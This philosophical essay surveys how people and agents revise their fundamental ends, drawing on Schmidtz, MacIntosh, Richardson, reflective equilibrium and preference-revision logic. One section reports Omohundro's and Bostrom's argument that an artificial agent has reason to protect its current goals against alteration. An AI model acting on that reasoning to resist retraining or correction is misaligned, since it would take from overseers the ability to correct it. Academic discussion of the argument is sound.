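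In *Theory of Valuation* (1939), Dewey uses a comic story by the essayist Charles Lamb to argue that we can't judge an end without considering the means. A house burns down with some pigs inside. The owners touch the scorched meat, lick their fingers and discover that they love roast pork, so from then on people build houses and burn them down whenever they want some. If we could judge the end alone, Dewey argues, there would be nothing absurd about this, since the people wanted roast pork and got it. It is absurd because they destroy a house each time, when there are other ways to cook a pig. He adds that every end, once achieved, becomes a cause of whatever happens next, so we can judge it by those effects too.

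The obvious objection is that burning down a house is bad only because people want houses, so the story shows that one of their ends conflicted with another. When they learn to use an oven, they will still love roast pork just as much. Similarly, a woman might give up her hope of becoming a concert pianist because the practice would leave no time for her children. She has learned that she shouldn't pursue this end, but she may want it for its own sake for the rest of her life.

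Dewey could reply that we don't have to take the desire for houses as given either, because we can judge it by what satisfying it requires and what effects it has. This is true, but we would then be judging it by some further desire. Each criticism relies on an end that nobody is criticising at the time. If we keep questioning these ends, we must either stop at one that has no further end to support it or return to one we have already used. Eames raises a related difficulty, asking how Dewey connects the values a person immediately experiences with the reasoning that follows.

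Whether it is a fault for ends to support each other in a loop depends on what the loop is supposed to do. Suppose an investor wants money in order to invest, and wants to invest in order to have money. He is right that money makes it possible to invest and that investing produces money. But someone who wanted neither would have no reason here to start wanting either. The loop can pass support from one end to the other, but that support has to come from outside the loop, for example because the investor enjoys investing or wants a house.

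Loops strengthen ends that a person already has some reason to hold. A woman who runs may have more energy for her work, and her work may pay for her running shoes, so each activity gives her an extra reason for the other. But the links in the investor's loop are also sound, so philosophers who think that attitudes can support one another without outside help still need to explain what a large network of ends has that his loop lacks.

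### Choosing an end in order to have one

Schmidtz describes how choosing a fundamental end can itself be a means to another end. His example is Kate, a teenager who has no idea what to do with her life but wants to settle on a career. She decides to become a surgeon, goes to medical school, and later comes to care about surgery for its own sake. Her choice served an end she already had, finding a career. Schmidtz calls this kind of end "maieutic", from the Greek word for midwifery, because people achieve it by giving birth to other ends.

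This seems to make surgery a means after all. Schmidtz answers that a person's reasons for choosing an end can differ from her reasons for pursuing it. If Kate had become a surgeon only for the prestige and then stopped caring about prestige, she would have no reason to continue. But once she has settled on a career, she no longer has to look for one, and her interest in surgery doesn't depend on that search. She may still value having a career, just as a man values his parked car even though he has to go after it only if the brake fails and it rolls away.

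Schmidtz uses another example to show that such ends become independent of the need they first met. Kate also wanted someone to share her life with, and came to love her husband. Then he died. If her devotion to him had been just a means of having someone to live for, she would have looked for a replacement. She couldn't, because she loved him in particular, and no one else could take his place.

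Schmidtz then argues that choosing a career or a husband is part of a more general search for something to live for. People who have something to live for have a stronger will to survive, so the search also serves survival, which people want without having chosen to. Kate's career and marriage then give her a new reason to survive, because she can't pursue them if she is dead. The chain of justification is therefore a loop, and Schmidtz claims that it leaves no end without a justification.

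Schmidtz argues that the circle isn't vicious, because its links are empirical claims, such as the claim that having something to live for helps people survive. But the investor's beliefs were also about matters of fact, so being empirical can't be enough. The better defence is that Kate's loop began with outside support, since she already wanted to survive and this gave her a reason to look for other ends. Schmidtz compares that original desire to a launching pad, which is left behind once it has been used. A critic can ask what supports the loop after that. If Kate's wish to survive now rests entirely on her career and marriage, and she acquired them because they would help her survive, the loop still depends on the original desire.

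Schmidtz concedes that his argument gives no reason to someone who doesn't want to live, unless another desire, such as a desire for happiness, can take the place of survival. He also says it shows only how people can rationally *choose* fundamental ends, not that the ends themselves are rational. This matters because Kate's need for a career gave her no more reason to become a surgeon than to become an astronaut.

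To compare possible ends, Schmidtz asks how much each would give a person to live for. In his example, Kate enjoys jazz guitar but plays so badly that her friends can't bear it, and surgery suits her better because she is good at it. He also thinks ends should be demanding but not overwhelming, and that it helps if other people depend on us. He worries about a chess grandmaster who is completely satisfied with chess partly because he can no longer care about anything else. If no option stands out, it can be rational to pick one and hope to grow into it. These are sensible tests of how well an end will serve the person who has it, but a fanatic's end could pass nearly all of them, since his cause may be demanding, his comrades may depend on him, and he may be very good at what he does.

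### Ends that other people respond to

Having an end helps Kate because of what it does for her. In *Preference-Revision and the Paradoxes of Instrumental Rationality*, MacIntosh (1992) considers ends that help because of how other people react to them. For example, a country whose only aim is to minimize harm to everyone might face an enemy that will attack unless it believes the country would retaliate. Retaliation would only add to the harm, so once attacked, the country would have no reason to retaliate. If the enemy knows this, a threat won't deter it.

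MacIntosh's solution is for the country to change its preferences so that it would want retaliation for its own sake if attacked, but would still want to avoid harm in all other circumstances. This makes the threat credible because the country would want to carry it out.

The following table adapts his figures. An attack does 50 units of harm and retaliation adds another 50. The enemy is certain to attack a country that would not retaliate, and has a 1 per cent chance of attacking one that would.

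| What the country would prefer after an attack | Chance of an attack | Harm if the enemy doesn't attack | Harm if the enemy attacks | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not to retaliate | 100% | 0 | 50 | 1 × 50 = 50 |
| To retaliate | 1% | 0 | 100 | 0.01 × 100 = 1 |

Changing its preference reduces the expected harm from 50 units to 1. The lower risk of attack reduces it by 49.5, and the small chance of having to retaliate adds 0.5. With these amounts of harm, the change is worthwhile whenever it cuts the risk of attack by more than half. MacIntosh adds up the harm prevented instead of the harm expected, and gets 98 for changing the preference and 50 for keeping it.

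If the enemy attacks anyway, a country with the old preference would accept 50 units of harm instead of causing 100. But this country no longer has that preference, and MacIntosh thinks a rational agent acts on the preferences it has at the time. The country acquired its new preference because of a calculation about harm, but it now wants retaliation as an end, not as a means of reducing harm. If it wanted retaliation only as a means, it would drop the preference as soon as deterrence failed, and the enemy would foresee this and not be deterred.

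The change should also be as small as possible. The country shouldn't come to love harm, or want to retaliate against an attacker whom nothing could have deterred. MacIntosh makes the same point about a puzzle invented by the philosopher Gregory Kavka. Someone offers you a million dollars if you intend tonight to drink a toxin tomorrow that will make you sick for a while. You will have the money before it is time to drink, so you will then have no reason to drink, and if you know this you can't sincerely intend to. MacIntosh thinks you should come to prefer drinking the toxin. You would still hate nausea, except when you had to be willing to cause it to get the money.

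Kavka objects that this is a way of corrupting oneself. It may be rational to arrange for one's preferences to change, perhaps by conditioning, or to hand the decision to a machine, but he thinks a rational person can't come to want retaliation just by seeing that wanting it would be useful. MacIntosh replies that the new preference looks corrupt only by the standard of the old one, which gave the person reason to make the change. He admits that real people may be unable to change so directly, and says that they should then weigh the drawbacks of conditioning themselves when deciding whether to do it.

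A harder objection is that the country has learned that it would be useful to *want* to retaliate, which seems to give it no reason to think better of retaliation. If someone offered you money to believe that the Earth was flat, the money would not be evidence about the Earth's shape. MacIntosh accepts that beliefs must be supported by evidence, but he sees no similar standard for fundamental ends, so on his view an end can't be defective if adopting it serves the ends a person already had. If he is right, the country's change is a rational revision. But if an end must be supported by something about its object, the country's calculation justifies acquiring the new end without supporting the end itself. I think this second view is more plausible, because retaliation after an attack is as pointless as it was before the country changed its ends.

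### Why agents usually keep the ends they have

An agent that makes the same calculation will usually decide to keep its ends as they are. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro makes this argument about artificial agents in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008). He imagines an agent that loves books, and an arsonist who could alter it so that it enjoyed burning them. The altered agent would be happy burning books, but the agent has to judge the change beforehand, while it still loves them. It can foresee that its future self would destroy them, so it has a strong reason to resist.

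The philosopher Nick Bostrom argues similarly in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). An agent is more likely to achieve its present ends if it still has them in the future, so it has a reason to protect them, whatever they are. MacIntosh agrees that it is generally best to keep one's preferences, because people who want something tend to bring it about. His argument for changing them and Omohundro's for protecting them both use present ends as the standard. They reach different conclusions only because wanting to retaliate has an effect on the enemy that is worth more than what the country expects to lose by acting on the new preference.

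Omohundro and Bostrom both allow for this exception. Omohundro says an agent might add a desire for revenge to its ends and reveal it to an opponent, and Bostrom says an agent might change its ends to make itself a more attractive partner. The exception depends on others being able to tell what the agent wants, since otherwise it could do as well by pretending. Another exception is an agent with ends about its own ends, such as a wish to become less selfish. An agent might also simplify its ends if it needed the memory they took up, though this is hardly a problem for people.

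Even with these exceptions, the argument fits people rather poorly, because it applies to an agent that can foresee a change in its ends and prevent it. Allport's student chose a course because it met at a convenient hour. He had no idea that it would give him a new end, so he had no reason to protect his old ones. People are also often unsure what their ends are. Bostrom suggests that this may be why they seem so willing to let their ends drift, since an apparent change may be a discovery about an end they already had.

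The argument also assumes that the agent wants something to happen whether or not it will still want it later. Schmidtz imagines Ulysses sailing towards the Sirens, whose song changes what sailors want. If Ulysses expected the song to take away his taste for broccoli, he would plan to eat something else. If he expected it to take away his wish to survive, he would have his crew tie him to the mast, because he wants to survive even if he stops wanting to. Many human ends are more like the taste for broccoli. A stamp collector need not be alarmed to learn that he will lose interest in stamps at sixty, but a mother who learned that she would stop caring about her children would try hard to prevent it.

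Some people seek a change in what they care about most. Bostrom gives the example of someone who isn't especially fond of children but decides to have a child because she expects to love this one for its own sake. She may already want to become a person who loves somebody in that way, in which case the change would serve an end she already has. On Schmidtz's account, she could be looking for someone to live for. Both explanations work only if she has an end that the new one will serve. They fit less well when someone is trying to learn to value a thing whose worth she can't yet see, which Agnes Callard calls aspiration.

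## How deliberation makes a vague end definite

Kate wanted a career before she knew which one, and that wish was too vague to act on. Many important ends are also vague. People want to live well, be good friends or do something useful, and they have to figure out what that would consist of before they can look for means to it. Philosophers disagree about whether figuring this out is reasoning about ends, and the dispute goes back to a remark of Aristotle's.

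### Aristotle's remark and its two readings

Aristotle writes in the *Nicomachean Ethics* that "it is not about ends, but about means that we deliberate." A doctor doesn't deliberate about whether to heal, or an orator about whether to persuade. Each starts with the end and looks for a way to achieve it. If there are several ways, he looks for the easiest and best. If there is only one, he asks how to bring that about, and keeps working backward until he reaches something he can do himself. If a step needs money and he can't get any, he gives up the plan.

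Read literally, this is close to Hume's view, since reasoning finds the instruments for reaching an end but doesn't change the end. Callard agrees that Aristotle holds the end fixed during deliberation, but finds a difference from Hume in Aristotle's comparison of deliberation with geometry. Someone constructing a square inside a circle must follow the rules of construction, and a drawing that only looks like a square won't do. Similarly, someone deliberating about how to become wealthy has to do it in a way that keeps the wealth good for her.

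On the other reading, deliberation also settles what an end consists in. The Greek phrase translated as "means" is literally "things toward the end", and Wiggins (1980) argues in *Deliberation and Practical Reason* that it covers two relations. A cloak keeps out the cold and a drug relieves pain, so each is an instrument for an end that was already definite. Other things are constituents of an end, so having them is already having all or part of it. A long talk with an old friend, for example, can be part of a good evening rather than a way to produce one. Someone who decides what to include in a good life is then choosing "things toward the end" and also settling what the end is.

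Wiggins draws support from Aristotle's claim that people's choices reveal their characters better than their actions do. This claim makes sense if choices show what a person thinks living well is, and Wiggins takes Aristotle to mean that a self-indulgent man's choices show his mistaken idea of it. The claim would be odd if people chose only means, since people with different characters can choose the same means, as when a burglar and a night nurse both choose quiet shoes. Aristotle also says that practical wisdom, his name for excellence in thinking about how to act, includes a true judgement of the end. Wiggins concludes that specifying the end is partly an intellectual problem.

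On this reading, the doctor takes healing for granted only while he is deciding how to treat a patient. At another time he may have deliberated about whether to become a doctor, or about what healing could mean for someone who is dying.

But if courage, justice and friendship are all parts of the ultimate end, no higher end can settle a conflict between them, and Wiggins has to leave such conflicts to a person's judgement of the situation. Readers who follow the medieval philosopher Thomas Aquinas avoid this difficulty by pointing to the last book of the *Ethics*, where Aristotle identifies perfect happiness with contemplation. People want contemplation only for itself, whereas they want the other virtues partly for the sake of something else. Conflicts between those virtues could then be judged against a common end. A person would still have to judge what contemplation requires of her when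 her neighbour is ill, however, so a single highest end would not remove the need for judgement.

Cammack (2013), in *Aristotle's Denial of Deliberation About Ends*, argues that Aristotle meant it literally when he said we do not deliberate about ends. If the "things toward the end" that he said we do deliberate about included the question of what the end is, his denial would exclude nothing. When he inquires into happiness, he also avoids the verb for deliberating and uses words for considering, examining and defining. For Aristotle, we deliberate only about what is in our power, such as where a general should pitch camp, and Cammack thinks he believed that we get our ends from nature and do not choose them. We can still reason about what those ends are, but he would not have called this deliberation.

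Cammack cites the philosopher Aurel Kolnai's early-1960s paper *Deliberation is of Ends* as an example of the opposite extreme, the view that we choose only ends. This view has some plausibility. A traveller choosing between a fast road and a beautiful one may know where both go and how long they take, but still have to decide whether she cares more about saving time or seeing the coast. Even so, some choices are only about means, as when one road is both faster and more beautiful.

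Wiggins and Cammack disagree about what Aristotle called deliberation, but both think people can reason about ends. For the question of how ends change, whether this reasoning can support a new end matters more than what we call it.

### Richardson's account of specification

The American philosopher Henry Richardson argues in *Practical Reasoning about Final Ends* (1994) that deliberation can make a vague end definite. His central idea is specification, which means replacing a vague version of an end with a more definite one, for example by saying how, when or for whom one wants to achieve it.

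Suppose Tom wants to be a good father to Ruth, who is fifteen and swims for her county. He has always assumed this means helping her go as far as her talent allows, so he drives her to the pool at five every morning. Then her coach tells him that Ruth has wanted to quit for two years and keeps going only because she thinks quitting would break his heart.

Some discoveries would have changed only Tom's plans. If he had learned that the chlorine was damaging Ruth's lungs, he could have found her another sport. The coach's news would also have changed only his plans if he had already been clear that being a good father meant giving her a childhood she enjoyed. But Tom learns from the news that his end was vague. He had never had to choose between developing her talent and respecting her wishes, because he thought she wanted to swim.

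In the chapter *Specifying ends*, Richardson presents specification as an alternative both to deducing what to do from a rule and to finding means to an end. Tom can't deduce the answer from the rule that he should be a good father, because he is unsure what the rule requires. More facts about causes and effects may not help either. He might know exactly how Ruth's life would go if she stopped and if she went on, and still not know which life a good father would want for her.

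Tom next thinks of ways to make the end definite. He considers three: developing Ruth's talents as far as possible, letting her do whatever she wants, and helping her learn to run her own life. He then compares them with other things he cares about. He wants Ruth to be honest with him and to keep her promises, including one to swim in a relay team until June. He also wants to judge himself by the same standard as a father to Ruth and to her younger brother, who has no special talent.

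| What being a good father might consist in | Honesty | Keeping promises | One standard for both children |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developing Ruth's talents | Fits badly: she hid her feelings to protect his hopes | Fits well: she would finish the season | Fits badly: it gives him little to do for her brother |
| Letting her do whatever she wants | Fits well: she would have nothing to hide | Fits badly: she could drop the team tomorrow | Fits well |
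| Helping her learn to run her own life | Fits well: she could say what she wants | Fits well: running her life includes answering for her promises | Fits well |

Tom settles on the third. He tells Ruth that it is up to her whether she swims, and asks what she means to do about the relay team. He now wants her to be able to run her own life, both for its own sake and as part of being a good father. The coach's news supports the change because it showed him how his old idea of fatherhood had been affecting Ruth's honesty with him. If he changed his mind for that reason, the revision was rational.

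The table makes the comparison look more mechanical than it is. Richardson's dissertation, *Rational Deliberation of Ends* (1986), says that one should choose the specification that gives the best fit among *all* one's ends, and that a trained perception of the situation helps one notice which ends are involved. Tom might not have thought about his son if he hadn't seen the boy leave the room whenever people talked about medals. A less observant father could reason just as carefully from a shorter list of ends and reach a worse answer.

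This method works only if the original end leaves room for qualifications. Richardson points out that the ends we begin with need not be "absolute", meaning that they need not apply to every possible act. If Tom had been committed to supporting Ruth's swimming in all circumstances, he would have had to give up that commitment to make an exception for a daughter who hated it. But if he was committed in the way most parents are, he can add "as long as she wants to swim" and still regard it as the same commitment, made more exact.

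General principles also don't automatically take priority over particular judgements. Garver, in a review of *Practical Reasoning About Final Ends*, quotes Richardson's view that some of our firmest convictions about how to act are quite concrete. Tom may be surer that he was wrong to make Ruth race with a fever last winter than of any general idea of what fathers should do. If an idea of fatherhood implies that he was right, he can count that against it.

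### Whether deliberation finds an old end or makes a new one

A follower of Hume can accept nearly all of this but deny that Tom has acquired a new end, and say instead that he has only found out what he wanted all along. Fehige (2001), in *Instrumentalism*, develops this objection against Richardson, using Richardson's own example of a politician who plans to impress voters by being seen to help the homeless. As the politician imagines doing it, he begins to grasp how terrible their situation is, and the idea of using them for his campaign disgusts him. He comes to want to help them whether or not he is elected. Richardson says the politician has adopted a new final end, but Fehige says he has discovered one he already had.

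Fehige's answer depends on his definition of desire. Roughly, a person desires something for its own sake if the thought of it would please her when she pictured it fully and vividly, while calm and sober. A plumber busy with a dripping tap still desires his children's happiness, because the thought of it would please him if it came to mind. By the same definition, the politician already wanted to help the homeless before he pictured their lives. Finding out what we want can be hard work, and we can get it wrong, but Fehige thinks this kind of reflection detects ends and does not create them.

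Fehige argues that the alternative makes little sense. A desire is always a desire for something. If someone would stop wanting a thing as soon as he looked at it a little harder, he asks, in what sense did he ever want it? Fehige would probably say that Tom only ever wanted Ruth to swim in a way that didn't make her miserable, and the coach told him that swimming was making her miserable.

This is a plausible account of why Tom gave up his old idea of fatherhood, but a less convincing one of why he adopted the new idea. Before he heard the news, he might have liked the thought of letting Ruth do whatever she wanted just as much as the thought of helping her run her own life. If so, he had no preference between the two for deliberation to discover. He came to prefer one by comparing it with his other ends.

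Even if Tom's other ends supported only one answer from the start, he may not have wanted it yet. A detective may have all the evidence that the butler did it and not yet believe it. When she puts the evidence together, she forms a new belief that the evidence supports. Tom's other ends could support his new end in the same way. Fehige would reply that desires differ from beliefs here, because to desire something is just to be disposed to be pleased by the thought of it. But by this definition, people already have every end they would acquire by imagining things more fully, including ends they have never acted on or thought about. It is more natural to say that the politician was ready to care about the homeless but hadn't yet begun to.

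The politician is not a clear case of specification, because helping the homeless isn't a more definite version of winning an election. If he had always had a vague wish to serve the public, he may have specified that wish, but otherwise he has gained an end that wasn't part of the old one. Garver gives a similar example of someone who sets out to become a doctor and finds law school more attractive the more she learns about medicine. She may be making a vague wish for a worthwhile career more definite. But if her end was to be a doctor, she has replaced it, and specification can't explain the change.

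Richardson also considers an objector who grants that deliberation can modify ends but denies that it can do so rationally. He has to answer this objection, because he agrees with Humeans that a person's reasons for acting must be connected with what can motivate her. Tom's revision meets that condition. He already wanted to be a good father, so he has a motive to do whatever he comes to see as part of being one. Richardson considers the revision rational because the new end fits with Tom's other ends.

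Many Humeans already allow that we can rationally criticise ends for being inconsistent, but fit requires more than consistency. Tom could have kept pushing Ruth to swim while hoping that she would be honest with him. It was possible to achieve both, but the pushing was making her honesty harder to achieve.

### When several specifications fit equally well

The Humean thinks that Tom's old ends already contained the answer. A sceptic about specification worries, on the contrary, that a person's ends often don't favour any one answer. Suppose Tom thinks of a fourth possibility, that being a good father means sharing whatever Ruth comes to love. This might fit with honesty, promises and fairness to her brother just as well as helping her to run her own life does. If so, he seems to have no reason to prefer either one.

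Richardson first answers that Tom should look at the situation again. He may notice that Ruth has started taking long walks alone, and that he values her privacy, which fits badly with wanting to share everything she loves. Further thought will break many ties in this way, but it isn't guaranteed to break them all, and Richardson accepts that such reasoning has no particular point where it must stop. As he puts it in a sentence that Garver quotes, "It is the sovereign deliberator who declares closure", not some ultimate principle.

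The sceptic can fairly object that Tom could declare the question closed without having a reason for his answer. If two specifications really are tied, his choice between them is arbitrary. But the coach's news can still give him a reason to abandon his old specification, even if it doesn't determine exactly what should replace it. Similarly, a driver at a fork where both roads lead home has a good reason not to turn round, even though she has no reason to choose left over right.

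A different problem arises when two sets of goals are almost equally coherent. *Practical Reasoning Through Coherent Goal Specification* (2001), a dissertation on how people should specify their goals, warns that small changes in circumstances can radically alter which set is the most coherent. If Tom always adopted the best fit, he might encourage Ruth's independence in March, share her hobbies in April and go back to encouraging her independence in May. She would be worse off than if he had stuck to either. The dissertation concludes that coherence, as philosophers normally understand it, isn't enough for rationality and needs some stability over time. Richardson could partly allow for this by counting Tom's wish to be a steady parent, and any promises he has made to Ruth, among the ends that a specification has to fit.

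Fit is also only as good as the ends a person brings to it. A father who cared about little except his own reputation might find that developing his daughter's talents fitted his other ends well, since her medals would impress the neighbours. In the chapter *Sources and limits* (1994), Richardson adds that norms that support one another must also be acceptable on reflection. This requirement would rule out the father's concern for his reputation if he felt ashamed of it on reflection, but not if he had thought about it and was content.

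### Deliberating about an ultimate end

Being a good father may be only part of a larger end, such as living well. Richardson's dissertation defines an ultimate end as one that a person values *solely* for its own sake. Democracy isn't an ultimate end for someone who also values it for curbing corruption, but living well seems to be one, because people don't want it for the sake of anything else. Many philosophers who accept that Tom can reason about fatherhood would deny that he can reason about an ultimate end.

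In *Sources and limits*, Richardson traces part of their resistance to a view he calls normative foundationalism. On this view, deliberation about lesser ends gives us reasons only by drawing them from an ultimate end, which we cannot deliberate about. Tom's reasons for changing his idea of fatherhood would come from his idea of living well. If he questioned that too, he would have nothing left to draw reasons from.

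Garver explains the alternative with a remark by the philosopher Charles Taylor about contemplation, which for Aristotle is part of a good life. Taylor says that a life is good partly because it includes contemplation, so saying that contemplation belongs to the good life doesn't tell us why it is good. An ultimate end can therefore organise a person's other ends without being what makes them worth having, and those other ends can give her reasons to revise it.

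Tom might discover this for himself. Suppose he has always thought that living well means achieving difficult things. When Ruth stops swimming, he finds that what he misses is talking to her in the car on the way to the pool. He is certain that those conversations were among the best parts of his life and that they achieved nothing. Either he is wrong about the conversations or his idea of living well is too narrow, and he is much surer about the conversations. He therefore has a reason to change his idea of living well that doesn't come from any higher end.

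A foundationalist could reply that Tom has merely found a new foundation in his certainty that the conversations were good. But he could come to doubt that they were good too, for instance if he learned that Ruth had dreaded the drives and talked only to keep him cheerful. He has to take something for granted whenever he deliberates, but it needn't be the same thing each time. Tom's ends also have the outside support that the investor's loop lacked, since he was sure that the conversations were good before he asked how they fitted into his life.

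Richardson replies to the foundationalist by describing realistic cases in which people deliberate about an ultimate end and seem to have good reasons for their conclusions. These cases can show that such reasoning is possible, though a foundationalist may still redescribe each one as an appeal to some deeper end. Richardson still accepts some hierarchies of ends. In *Ends in deliberation* (1994), he says that one end can be more final than another because people recognise it as regulating or overriding the other, at least in certain contexts. Tom may use his idea of living well to decide how much overtime he works, and what he learns from his daughter may still change that idea.

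## What happens when two values turn out to conflict

Tom found an idea of fatherhood that fitted the other things he cared about, but sometimes two values can't be reconciled this way. Helen lets her cat roam because she thinks an animal should live as it likes, and she also loves the birds that nest in her garden. She wants both for their own sake, and for years she thought she had both. Then she fits a camera to the cat's collar and sees it kill a brood of fledglings.

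The film shows that she can't have both ends in full, at least in that garden, but not that either was a mistake. She might change her plans and not her ends. If she has always cared more about the birds, she will keep the cat indoors and still wish it could roam. But this assumes she had already decided how much of the cat's freedom she would give up for the birds. She had no reason to decide that while she thought she could have both, so she may now face a question about her ends that she has never answered.

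### Adjusting principles and judgements to each other

John Rawls proposed a method for answering such questions called reflective equilibrium, which Norman Daniels developed further. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium*, a person starts from her considered judgements, the moral opinions she holds when she is well informed and calm and has nothing to gain from the answer. She then looks for general principles that account for them. Where a principle and a judgement conflict, she changes one or the other, and she continues until her principles and judgements are consistent.

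Helen has held the principle that nobody should confine an animal that wants to be free. After watching the film, she thinks she ought to stop her cat from killing birds, which would mean confining it. She could drop that judgement and tell herself that killing birds is what cats do. Instead she amends her principle to allow confinement when an animal's freedom costs other animals their lives. But this implies that somebody ought to cage the sparrowhawk that hunts over the same garden, and she is certain that nobody should. So she tries another principle, that people must answer for the harm their own animals do. This applies to her cat but not to the hawk. It also implies that her family would be responsible for any harm done by the ferrets her son wants to buy, which she had never considered.

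So far Helen has only fitted a principle to opinions she already had, with small adjustments, which produces a narrow reflective equilibrium. Rawls and Daniels wanted a wide one, in which a person also considers rival principles, the arguments for and against them, and her other relevant beliefs. Helen might read a philosopher who thinks a fledgling's death matters just as much when a hawk causes it, or ask an ecologist whether cats affect the number of birds. She may revise any of her opinions. Rawls treats even firm convictions, such as opposition to religious intolerance, as only "provisional fixed points".

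Daniels adds a condition that partly answers the worry about loops. A wider theory gives a principle new support only if it rests partly on judgements other than the ones the principle was meant to fit. Suppose Helen believes that owners are generally responsible for what they own. If she believes this because of cases like dogs that bite children and trees that fall on neighbours' cars, the belief strengthens her principle about cats. If she believes it only because it condemns what her cat did, she is counting one judgement twice, which is similar to the problem with the investor's loop.

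The method has no fixed rule for what to revise. According to another encyclopedia article, *Reflective Equilibrium*, a person decides case by case, going by what seems most likely to be correct on reflection. Daniels, in an earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, says that people reach the best equilibrium when they no longer want to revise any part of it, because the parts together are as credible to them as they can be. Someone who started out surer about cats than about birds could follow the same steps as Helen and end up letting the cat out.

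Reaching an equilibrium also does not guarantee that a person's ends will change, because the method produces judgements about what is right. Helen could be convinced that the cat belongs indoors and still feel as much delight as ever when it slips out over the wall. Her end has changed only if her wants have come to match her judgement.

### Whether consistency can test a value

In *Can We Change Values?*, an episode of their podcast Minds Almost Meeting, Agnes Callard and the economist Robin Hanson disagree about how far a person can get by making her values consistent. Hanson argues that people pick up values quickly and carelessly, from parents and films among other places, so they should be ready to reconsider nearly all of them. He proposes testing values much as we test beliefs. A person can compare the choices she makes in similar cases, and if they differ more than she can accept,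 she can revise the values behind them. As with beliefs, she can't question all her values at once, so she holds most of them fixed while she examines the rest.

Callard replies that she loves buying dresses but also wants room for herself in her bedroom. Seeing that these desires conflict "doesn't tell you which way to go", so she still has to decide which is more fundamental to her. She might decide by appealing to a higher value, but then she isn't questioning that higher value. Hanson answers that buying dresses is a strategy, not a value. He may be right about dresses, but Callard's point also applies to Helen, because her film gives her as much reason to give up a roaming cat as to give up a garden full of birds.

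Callard also thinks that consistency can bring about only "pretty shallow" changes. A person seeking consistency eventually reaches something she values more than consistency, and the thought of changing it repels her. She will have made her desires consistent, but what matters most to her will not have changed.

Hanson offers a change in his own values as a test. Libertarianism was important to him until he began to study how cultures evolve. He came to think that many familiar sets of values might die out because they were not adaptive enough, so he began to care more about adaptiveness. He also noticed that the adaptive cultures of the past had not been very libertarian. He had never had to rank the two values because he had assumed they went together. Once he saw that they probably conflicted, he could no longer give both a high priority, and he became much less libertarian. He compares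 this to taking a partner for granted, since people may not ask how much they would sacrifice to keep a partner until they might lose them.

This was a substantial change, but consistency alone can't easily explain it. Hanson learned from history that a libertarian culture might not last. That didn't show that lasting matters more than liberty, and a more devoted libertarian could have read the same books and decided to enjoy liberty while it lasted. Hanson may want a culture to be adaptive so that the other things he values in it survive. In that case adaptiveness is a derived goal, and he gave it more weight because he learned that those things were in danger. If he wants adaptiveness for its own sake, Callard is right that something besides the inconsistency must have led him to favor it over liberty.

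Her point about direction is sound for any two values alone, but people rarely have only two. Helen was surer about the hawk than about her amended principle, so she knew which to change. Hanson can say that this is what he meant by holding other values fixed.

The charge of shallowness is less convincing, because it assumes the same values will prevail in every conflict. Helen, like Tom, needn't take the same things for granted each time, so a series of modest changes could add up to a large one. But each step has to start from something she already cares about. Callard gives the example of a disagreement between generations. Older people may love the country they grew up in, while younger people care much less about it. The old can't persuade the young by appealing to consistency unless the values of the young already commit them to caring, and the young may have consistent values that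 don't. Callard thinks aspiration could succeed where consistency fails, if the young already care a little.

Hanson would include both aspiration and consistency in a set of tools. He thinks a person should choose between them based on how wrong she expects her values to be, which she can estimate from how much they changed when she examined them in the past. Someone who expects to make small corrections may need only consistency.

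### What else has to change

Philosophers often appeal to reflective equilibrium, but Beisbart, Betz and Brun (2021) note in *Making Reflective Equilibrium Precise* that almost nobody had tried to state it formally. Logicians have done more work on the narrower question of what else has to change once one preference has changed.

Suppose Helen can let the cat roam, build it a fenced run, or keep it indoors, and before the film she ranks these options in that order. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preference Logic* (2025) describes Sven Ove Hansson's four kinds of preference change. In a revision, Helen gains a preference, such as one for indoors over roaming. In a contraction, she loses a preference without gaining the opposite one. Addition brings in a new option, for example when a friend offers to adopt the cat. Subtraction removes an option, as when her landlord forbids the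 run.

Even a contraction can require a person to give up other preferences. If Helen stops preferring roaming to indoors, she can't go on preferring both roaming to the run and the run to indoors, because together these imply that she prefers roaming to indoors. Hansson represents an undecided person by several rankings, and counts her as preferring one option to another only if all the rankings agree.

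Suppose the film makes her prefer indoors to roaming. If she also keeps her old preferences, she ends up with a circle in which she prefers roaming to the run, the run to indoors, and indoors to roaming. Leaving ties aside, she can avoid this in three ways.

| New ranking, best first | Old comparison she keeps | Old comparisons she reverses |
|---|---|---|
| Indoors, roaming, run | Roaming over run | 2 |
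| Run, indoors, roaming | Run over indoors | 2 |
| Indoors, run, roaming | None | 3 |

Hansson's rule is to change as little as possible. If we measure change by counting reversed comparisons, the rule excludes the last ranking but leaves the other two tied. Logicians who study beliefs would break the tie by deciding in advance which beliefs a person should give up first. Hansson thinks such priorities don't suit preferences, because Helen can make room for her new preference by changing where either indoors or roaming falls in her ranking. In his model, the new preference comes with information about which options it "loosens", and those options move first. If the film has changed how she feels about roaming, roaming drops to the bottom and she builds the run. If she changed her mind because the cat looked contented on the windowsill, indoors rises to the top and the other two stay in their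 old order.

Hansson and his co-author Till Grüne-Yanoff have good reasons for wanting small changes. Every extra change takes thought and may create a new inconsistency. Helen may also have worked hard to reach her old preferences, and her long-term plans depend on her wanting roughly the same things over time. But these are reasons against needless change to any preferences, so they would protect a cruel person's ranking just as well as Helen's.

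Haret and Wallner (2021), in *An AGM Approach to Revising Preferences*, resolve the conflict differently, by ranking the comparisons. "AGM" stands for Alchourrón, Gärdenfors and Makinson, whose theory of belief revision the paper adapts. The procedure starts with the new preference and every old comparison that isn't part of the conflict. It then adds back the disputed comparisons in order of rank, highest first, skipping any that would complete a circle.

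If Helen ranks "roaming over run" above "run over indoors", her final order, from best to worst, is indoors, roaming, run. If she ranks "run over indoors" higher, it is run, indoors, roaming. If she ranks them equally, she gives up both and has no view about where the run belongs. A fourth option that was always at the bottom, such as abandoning the cat, stays there in all three cases.

When two preferences conflict, a person's ranking of which to keep need not match how strongly she wants each thing. A man may care only slightly which side of the bed he sleeps on and still never change his mind about it, while someone else may be desperately in love and lose interest within days.

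Haret and Wallner also set out postulates, conditions that a revision should meet whatever procedure produces it. For example, the result must keep the new preference, draw only on that preference and the old ranking, and preserve comparisons outside the conflict. Their representation theorems show that any method that meets all the postulates can be described as following a ranking of the old comparisons. If Helen builds the run, an observer can therefore infer from the result that she acts as though her preference for the run over indoors outranked her preference for roaming over the run.

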